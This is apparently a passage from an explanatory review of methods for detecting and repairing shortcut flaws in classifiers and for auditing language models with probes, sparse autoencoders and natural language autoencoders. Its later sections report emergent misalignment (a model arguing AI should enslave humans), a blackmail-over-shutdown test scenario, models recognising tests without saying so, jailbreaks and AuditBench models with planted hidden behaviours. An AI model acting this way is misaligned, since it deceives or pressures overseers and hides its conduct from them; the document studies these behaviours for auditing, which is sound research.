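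Of the regions GPT-4o flagged as irrelevant, 87% contained part of a tag. The figure was 100% for GPT-5 and 42% for the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The researchers had chosen the X-rays on which the network was most confident, because shortcuts tend to make a network confident. This raised the share of images with tags from 25% to 56% without anyone searching for tags, which partly solves the problem of choosing what to inspect. However, the accuracy figures don't measure how many tags the language models missed, or how they would judge a network without the flaw. The test also used a flaw that is visible and separate from the knee, unlike a blur.

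Other methods start from the model's mistakes. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) describes a program that captions misclassified images and extracts recurring words. It linked "flower" to errors involving ants and "cave" to errors involving wardrobes. Neither bias was already known. *ViG-Bias* (2024) reports that adding visual explanations improved several methods of this kind on three datasets. But these methods need images on which the shortcut fails, and a test set with the same flaw as the training data may contain few or none.

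*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent that runs experiments to find out what a vision model relies on. The agent makes a guess, generates or edits images to test it, and records the model's scores. It then predicts which new images will score high or low, and starts again if the predictions are wrong. On 130 models with planted reliances, its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of three simpler methods. The agent also found previously unreported reliances in widely used models. For instance, YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving, gave pedestrians higher scores when there was a crosswalk in the picture.

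The agent found some flaws without a hint, which changes the conclusion for flaws that a person could see and name. Its success isn't evidence that the maps reveal such flaws, because it works mainly by black-box experiments. The agent can also stop too early. It found both attributes in four of five models that required two at once, but in only one of five models that responded to either. It also did worse when a model's reliance ran against common associations, as with an apron detector that prefers aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's expectations limit which hypotheses the agent tests, so it may overlook some of the same flaws that people do.

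## Tracing a flaw to the data, confirming it and repairing it

An odd heatmap or caption can make developers suspect a flaw. Before repairing it, they need to find out which training examples caused it and whether the model really uses the feature they suspect.

### Which training examples are responsible

The direct way to measure the effect of a training example is to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for a million examples would mean training a million models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect from a single trained model. If z is one of n training examples,

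change in test loss after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, or error, on one example, and its gradient ∇L shows how that loss changes with each parameter. The Hessian, H, is a table of how the slopes of the average training loss change as the parameters change. A training example has a large influence if it shifts the parameters in a direction that changes the test example's loss a lot but raises the average training loss only slightly. A positive result means that the example helped, because removing it would raise the test loss.

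Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and gives θ as its answer to everything. With a loss of ½(θ − y)², training sets θ to the average of the recorded answers. Say 100 recorded answers average 3, so θ is 3, and one of them is 6. For a test example whose right answer is 5, the test gradient is 3 − 5 = −2, the gradient for the training answer of 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 would raise the test loss by (1/100) × (−2) × (−3) = 0.06. Retraining without it raises the loss by 0.061, from 2 to 2.061.

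For a model with p parameters trained on n examples, computing and inverting H takes about np² + p³ operations. With a million parameters, p³ alone is a billion billion. Koh and Liang avoid building H by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient directly, in steps that each take about as much computation as a gradient. They do this once, then multiply the result by the gradient of every training example.

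For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining. But the formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Both assumptions are usually false for neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that the estimates were fairly accurate for small networks, often wrong for deep ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs.

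The formula also applies to one example at a time, while a flaw in the data usually affects many. If 400 training images carry the same hospital tag, removing one changes almost nothing, because the model still learns to use the tag from the other 399.

For large language models, researchers need approximations of H that take less computation. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them by training pairs of small language models. One model in each pair was trained on a full collection of text, and the other on the same collection without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, such as the use of "himself". The researchers confirmed that only the first model had learned the fact or pattern from those sentences, then checked whether the methods gave those sentences high scores. On average the high-scoring sentences were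 relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. In earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring only 30% to 55% of the time. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) adds that, in several recent studies of large language models, influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

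### A red square on the sheep

Even a correct list of influential images doesn't show which part of each image mattered. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, tried to find that part. They added a red square to the corner of the training photographs of sheep, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The test photographs had no squares, and the network often misclassified the sheep in them as cows.

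Grad-CAM, applied to one of these misclassified sheep, mainly highlighted the sheep, since the test image contained no square. Bacha and George therefore looked at the training images instead:

1. They compared the gradient of the test image with the gradient of each training image, using a score that is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. This resembles an influence function without H. They preferred it because influence functions tended to return outliers.
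2. For the training images with the most extreme scores, they calculated how much a small change in each pixel would change the score.

The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the pixel map highlighted the square.

To check such maps, they took 1,000 pairs of training and test images from another collection. They kept only the highest-scoring 20% of each training image's pixels, trained the network on the result for one more step, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead. The maps seem to identify pixels that affect the network's loss on the test image.

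The sheep experiment is weaker evidence that the method would reveal a flaw nobody suspected. Bacha and George started from an error, which was easy to find because the test images had no squares. If those images had included squares, the network would probably have classified the sheep correctly. In a larger experiment, they varied the share of dog photographs with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%, and the maps highlighted the patch more as that share grew. But the test images contained the patch.

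### Grouping the errors

When a model makes many errors, a developer can look for what they have in common. A slice is a group of examples that share something a specialist would recognise, such as pictures of cows on sand. Slice discovery is the search for slices on which the model does worse than elsewhere, without anyone naming or labelling them beforehand.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) describes two such algorithms. Each turns every held-out image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists, then clusters the lists, taking the model's errors into account. A person looks at the images in a cluster and guesses what they share, and the guess then has to be checked.

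In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, the background rule made 50 errors. An ideal algorithm would sort these errors into 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass, and the common background in each group would be obvious.

*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) combines this idea with influence functions, grouping test examples that the training data influenced in similar ways. The user sets a maximum accuracy and a minimum size, and the program keeps splitting each cluster until the model's accuracy on it is low enough to report or the cluster becomes too small. With a minimum size of 20, it could report the 25 cows on sand, but not the five that would appear in a held-out fifth of the photographs. On a benchmark of slice discovery tasks, the method outperformed *Domino* (2022), then the leading algorithm, in every setting except one that involved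 wrongly labelled brain recordings.

### Changing only the suspected feature

A cluster of failing images or a highlighted patch gives developers a hypothesis. To test it, they can change the suspected feature, leave everything else alone and see whether the model's answer changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped the markers between two X-rays. Text is harder to edit because removing a word often changes the sentence's meaning and may change the right answer.

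Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the whole process for text classifiers. They applied it to BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, both trained to label the second sentence of each MultiNLI pair true, possibly true or false. It works like this:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any example, such as "the second sentence contains *no*, *not* or *never*". This produced 625 candidates.
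2. Language models check and correct the programs, and duplicates are merged, which left 172.
3. A statistical test looks for patterns that are linked to one of the answers, first in one part of the data and then in another. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten best.
4. To see whether a classifier might use a pattern, the program finds examples where the pattern is present but points to the wrong answer. For negation, these are pairs with a "not" in the second sentence whose right answer isn't "false". If the classifier answers "false" more often there than in a control group without negation, the pattern passes.
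5. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer the same. The program from the first step confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model judges whether the right answer is unchanged. The pattern counts as confirmed if its removal reliably lowers the classifier's probability for the linked answer by more than a set minimum.

The fifth step is needed because sentences with a negation may differ from other sentences in ways that also affect the classifier. All ten patterns passed the fourth step for both models, but the rewriting test confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The results were the same for three random seeds. The table shows five of the patterns. An odds ratio of 2.86 means the odds of the linked answer are 2.86 times as high when the pattern is present.

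| Pattern | Linked answer | Odds ratio | Average change in that answer's probability after removal | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | True | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Possibly true | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| The second sentence contains a negation | False | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
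| The sentences contain opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | False | 8.05 | −10.1 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, and "never", "none" or "no" in the second | False | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

The pattern most strongly linked to an answer in the data was the only one the test didn't confirm for either model. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true, and the three patterns that affected BERT but not RoBERTa are good evidence for it. But this pattern is a poor example. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing a negation, but it occurs in only about 1% of the pairs labelled "false", so there may have been too few examples to confirm the effect.

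On film reviews, the program found that words such as "terrible" were strongly linked to the right answer, but removing them while keeping the review's opinion had almost no effect. None of the 13 patterns tested on two collections of reviews passed. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect.

The method can find only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes shortcuts based on topic or style. The rewriting is also imperfect. Of 100 accepted rewrites checked, 94 kept the right answer. If several patterns occur in one example, the language model removes them together, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of each one.

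Ravuru and Srivastava then used the programs to help repair classifiers. On a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, six of their ten patterns contained words for particular groups of people. The program was not told about any groups, but it found six of the eight that human annotators had labelled, missing only men and women. Retraining BERT on data balanced with these patterns raised its worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. The published figure for the same kind of repair with hand-labelled groups is 70.1%. On a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words, a different repair raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%.

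### Ways to repair a model

The simplest repair is to delete the flawed feature from the data and retrain the model. This works for a tag in the corner of a photograph but is harder when the feature is a person's sex or the colour of a whole image. Researchers have developed several other methods.

**Training for the worst group.** Instead of the average loss over all the examples, group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

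minimise over the parameters: the highest average loss in any group

In the cow and camel example, the method would favour the shape rule, because the background rule fails on every cow on sand. It does this by giving each group a weight that grows when the group's loss is high. The method can still fail if a large network memorises the 25 cows on sand, so developers also have to limit how closely the network fits the training data.

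**Retraining the last layer.** Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, assumes that the network has learned to recognise both the animal and the background, and that only its last layer gives the background too much weight. Developers freeze the other layers and retrain the last one on an equal number of photographs from each group. The size of the smallest group limits that number, so with only 25 photographs of cows on sand, they could use 25 from each of the four groups, or 100 in all.

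**Penalising the wrong reasons.** If people mark the irrelevant regions of each training image, developers can add a penalty to the loss whenever feature attribution gives those regions high scores. A colour cast has no region of its own, so a method called RR-ClArC penalises a concept instead. It uses the concept activation vector v and the sensitivity S = ∇h(a) · v from TCAV:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × S²

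The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. P-ClArC, a related method that needs less computation, removes differences along the direction v from the activations, so later layers can't use them.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) repairs a flawed model by adding counterexamples to its training data. An image generator changes each training image just enough to change the model's answer. For example, it might turn the grass behind a cow into sand, so that the model answers "camel". A teacher, who would normally be a human expert, then labels the new image. If it still shows a cow, the model changed its answer for a bad reason, and CFKD adds the image to the training set with the label "cow". This adds examples to rare groups, such as cows on sand, without anyone having to label the groups first.

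### How well the repairs worked

Delzer and Bender compared these methods under difficult conditions, with little data and very strong shortcuts. They used five image tasks:

- judging the brightness of a small square, with the background's brightness as the shortcut;
- recognising a smile, with the strength of a watermark as the shortcut;
- recognising blond hair, with the person's sex as the shortcut;
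- detecting cancer in tissue samples from two hospitals, which had different colour casts;
- judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the shortcut.

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, one with two rare groups out of four and one with a single rare group. Each version had 800 training images, with eight in each rare group, and 200 validation images for choosing settings, with only two in each rare group. The groups in the follicle data were more balanced, and the smallest had 93 training images.

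The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies, in percent, on separate test images. Here the methods that need group labels received the true ones.

| Task and number of rare groups | Before repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, one | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
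| Smiles, two | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiles, one | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, two | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond hair, one | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Cancer, two | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Cancer, one | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

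The three explanation-based methods generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and CFKD was best in six of the nine cases. But CFKD failed on the cancer images with one rare group, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because only a specialist could judge whether the generated tissue images were realistic.

Some features of the comparison favoured CFKD. Its teacher was not a human expert but a second network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. DFR works best with data kept out of the original training, and here it had none. On most tasks, the flawed model already classified DFR's 32 balanced images almost perfectly, so DFR could learn little from them. With 372 images on the follicle task, DFR came second. Delzer and Bender had both worked on CFKD before, so an independent comparison would be useful.

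The need for true group labels is a more serious problem, because developers rarely have them. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters relevance maps. The labels were almost perfect for the squares, but in four of the nine cases the researchers could not get usable labels. In the smiles case with two rare groups, SpRAy placed 30 images in the group of unsmiling people with a strong watermark, but only six belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the groups by hand on a plot, and they already knew which flaw they were looking for.

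Some of SpRAy's apparent mistakes may have been real shortcuts other than the ones the researchers were studying. In the cancer images, it picked out a black bar that appeared only in healthy samples, and in the hair images, it grouped people by background colour.

Poor labels could make a repair harmful. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC reduced average group accuracy on the follicles from the unrepaired model's 72.5% to 68.8%.

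Even with correct labels, developers have to choose settings such as λ and the layer at which to intervene, normally by picking whatever does best on the validation images. Ordinary validation accuracy doesn't show which settings remove the flaw, because the validation images contain it too. Before repair, the model for squares with two rare groups scored 97.5% on the validation images and 51.1% on the balanced test. Averaging accuracy over groups helps, but with two images in a rare group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right about half the time on such images has a 25% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one gets both right by luck.

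Delzer and Bender saw the effects of this in the blond-hair task with one rare group, where P-ClArC scored best on the validation images when applied at the first layer but best on the test images when applied at the sixth. RR-ClArC had the most settings to tune, and its results varied widely. Group DRO gave smaller but steadier improvements, probably because it had only one main setting and so offered fewer chances to pick a model that scored well on validation by chance.

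## Auditing language models from the inside

The repairs that Delzer and Bender compared suit a classifier with one task and a collection of images that people can look through. General-purpose language models are harder to check because nobody can list the prompts they will receive, and they learned from far more text than anyone could read. Developers therefore run alignment audits to investigate whether a model has hidden or unintended behaviours. Auditors can learn a lot by talking to the model, but they can also examine its activations.

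### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of a text from a model's activations, such as whether the user wants help with something harmful. It is usually a logistic regression, like the model the pneumonia team chose, with one weight for each activation. Probes take little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. But as with TCAV, someone has to choose the property and collect examples of it.

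A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f measures how active that feature is. Training reduces the difference between the two sides while keeping most of the f's at zero. If the direction (1, 0, 1) stands for Italy and (0, 2, 0) for questions, the autoencoder would rewrite the activations (3, 2, 3) as 3 × Italy + 1 × question.

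To find out what a feature stands for, researchers usually ask a language model to describe the texts that activate the feature most. These labels can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Auditors also have a lot to read, because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). As a preliminary remedy, researchers averaged the activations over each turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and incorrectly answered 95. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic,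 while the most active averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from a set of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with averaged features, compared with 95% with ordinary ones.

### Two disappointing tests in 2025

If features correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them might ignore accidental patterns and so work better on unfamiliar data. Two teams tested this idea in 2025.

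Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Some probes used a language model's activations directly, while others used up to 128 sparse autoencoder features, those whose average activity differed most between the two answers. The researchers then considered a developer who picks whichever method does best on validation data for each task. With plenty of data, this developer would choose the sparse autoencoder for 14 of the tasks and would get slightly worse results on new data, on average, than if it hadn't been an option. Sparse autoencoders also didn't help on average when data was scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

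In eight of the tasks, the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. On these tasks, probes built on features often did worse than ordinary probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the text was translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

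Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests. To test on unfamiliar data, they used new jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. Sparse autoencoders again did worse than linear probes, and the team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Both teams did find flaws in their data with sparse autoencoders. In a collection of human and ChatGPT writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. However, an ordinary probe also revealed this flaw when the researchers ran it over a large body of text and looked at where it was most active.

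Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the conclusions drawn from such tests, arguing that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a small classifier cope with unfamiliar data, so the results are weak evidence about whether the features are real. Marks considers it a fairer test to let people use their understanding of the features to discard irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model to decide which features were relevant. On two tasks, discarding the others raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen between familiar and unfamiliar data.

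### Turning activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Its developers train it on activations for which they already know the answers. Oracles are convenient, but the question can suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question could raise or lower their oracles' scores by about 10%. One oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks.

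A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes activations without being given a question. It has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer turns a list of activations into text, and the activation reconstructor turns the text back into activations. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original model on some text and record its activations, h, at one token. For the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually used a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
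2. Put h into a fixed prompt in place of one token, and have the verbalizer write a description.
3. Give the reconstructor only this description, and have it produce its own version of the activations, ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the two lists:

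L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To put the loss on a common scale, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average activations, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left out 20% to 40% of the variation.

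The loss does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some NLAs began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of a passage.

One experiment suggests that the descriptions can capture something that affects the model's behaviour. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model usually chose the rhyme "rabbit". Before it had written anything, the NLA's description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations, a technique called steering.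 With enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". But the change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

NLAs take a lot of compute because they generate about 500 tokens for each activation list they describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

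### Why Claude answered in Russian

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic found that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one conversation, a distressed user who wrote entirely in English mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model kept treating Russian as the user's real first language. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne", so "vodka" doesn't seem to explain the behavior.

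They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched languages, each time to a different one. For each conversation, they counted how often the descriptions named the language of the eventual answer and how often they named other foreign languages. The descriptions named the answer's language persistently, long before the model began to reply, and hardly ever named the others. The NLA was therefore not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

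The model seemed to be inferring the user's "real" language from very little evidence, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would predict the answers better if it learned to detect traces of the original language in the English text. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

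This is a strong case because the descriptions led to a specific, correct prediction about the data. Only retraining without those pairs would prove that they caused the behaviour. It's also unclear how much the NLA was needed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each ten times for its five best hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the faulty translations among its first three guesses all ten times, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so six times. An auditor could have started from such a list and searched the data for each suggestion. The NLA's contribution may have been to show which suggestion to take seriously.

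In the same audit, researchers checked one case with a second white-box method. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question. A separate analysis, which used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the answer, also found that the model relied more on its own earlier result than on the tool's.

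### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The faulty translations caused a behaviour that resembled the fault, but other training data can have effects that its contents don't suggest. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, in work first released in 2025 and later published as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The model then sometimes gave harmful advice, or argued that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Someone searching the training examples for hostility towards people would not have found any, because the examples contained only insecure code.

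The purpose of the code mattered as well as its content. The model did not become broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

Sparse autoencoders have been more useful here than in the probing tests. OpenAI's *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) compared a model's features before and after this kind of training. Several features linked to misaligned characters had become more active, and one for a "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the retrained model, which is evidence that the feature causes misbehaviour and isn't just correlated with it. But the researchers already knew that the model misbehaved, and they had the earlier version for comparison.

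### Recognising a test

An audit also depends on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it and may not say that it has noticed. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which Claude could use for blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description from that run included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

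To measure test awareness more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activations at each one. They marked a transcript as test-aware if a grading program found signs of awareness in any description. Two of the researchers checked the grader on 186 descriptions and agreed with it 97% of the time.

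Researchers applied this method to seven tests of alignment and nine of capability. It marked more than 5% of the transcripts as test-aware on 10 of the 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. For comparison, the method marked 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic employees' coding sessions, both about designing tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and below 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to share them.

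Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. Steering the model towards activations associated with being tested raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and steering the other way lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences could have been due to chance.

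The percentages are not calibrated, so a figure of 26% can't be read as the model's confidence that it is being tested, or as the share of cases in which it detects a test. The rule of marking a transcript for any one positive description out of 50 is also arbitrary. If one description in 1,000 contained a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the rule would wrongly mark about 5% of transcripts, or 39% with 500 descriptions per transcript. The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, the model's output expressed suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected it, because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage containing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparing tests or conditions.

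### False details and missing explanations

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. In describing a text about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an outside test of the method. In that test, statements from the NLA that Anthropic trained on Claude Opus 4.6 were right 64% of the time when they concerned the theme of a text, 28% when they named a person, place or other entity, and 24% when they gave a detail.

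Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to statements that recur at several nearby tokens, since these are more often true. They also found that deleting a true statement from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable for checking individual statements. These checks all concern statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the text. Auditors most need the statements about the model's reasoning, which can't be checked this way.

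A low reconstruction loss doesn't show that a description explains the activations correctly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can carry enough information to identify a list of activations while being wrong about what they do. Similarly, "the man drinking a martini" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water.

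*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can reconstruct well even when almost all its statements are false. The experiment trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One began training in the usual way, with Claude's best guesses about what the model was thinking. The other began with statements that Claude had been told to make false. After training, the variance explained was 0.70 for the usual NLA and 0.68 for the other, but 99.3% of the second NLA's statements were false. Even for the usual NLA, the share of true statements fell from 21% to 7.6% as training improved the reconstruction.

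The false descriptions may work so well because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else, and the last word seems to matter most for the reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which deals with the last word, reached 0.67. More encouragingly, when Claude ended every guess with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, training removed the sentence from all the descriptions within 100 steps. The model and the training set were both small, and the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes far more true statements, so the problem may be less severe in larger models. But that NLA explains less of the variance (0.61), which is further evidence that better reconstruction does not always mean more accurate descriptions.

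Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four designs on artificial data built from known features. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

Researchers have begun to change how they train NLAs. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train the NLA to model the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single best guess. In three model families, this slowed the growth of false statements during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for true statements late in training, which made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they used the reward throughout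 training, the descriptions became vague.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that an NLA can bring out knowledge that a model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B, another small open model, to infer the date of a book passage, a blogger's age, and an essay writer's native language. It usually did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. However, the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions for questions like these. Longer training made the NLAs worse at some tasks, including dating the books, while their reconstructions kept improving. Mossing is also an author of the original NLA paper, so these results are not independent of it.

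### Finding behaviours that researchers have planted

To compare auditing tools, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of them from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The models don't readily disclose these behaviours.

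The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
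| Giving the model plain text to continue, with many prompts written automatically | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with many prompts written automatically | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with many prompts written automatically | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
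| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods. They worked well only when another language model wrote a variety of prompts, because the agent used the same techniques poorly by itself. For example, in two-thirds of the investigations where the agent could give the model plain text to continue, it never did.

The researchers also tested five white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On models that were less resistant to questioning, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it, but left the rate at about 34% when the model had learned it from example conversations. On the more resistant models, the white-box tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. In the hardest group, no tool, black-box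 or white-box, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

White-box tools made a clear difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 investigations when it used chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with sparse autoencoders, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with the best black-box tool.

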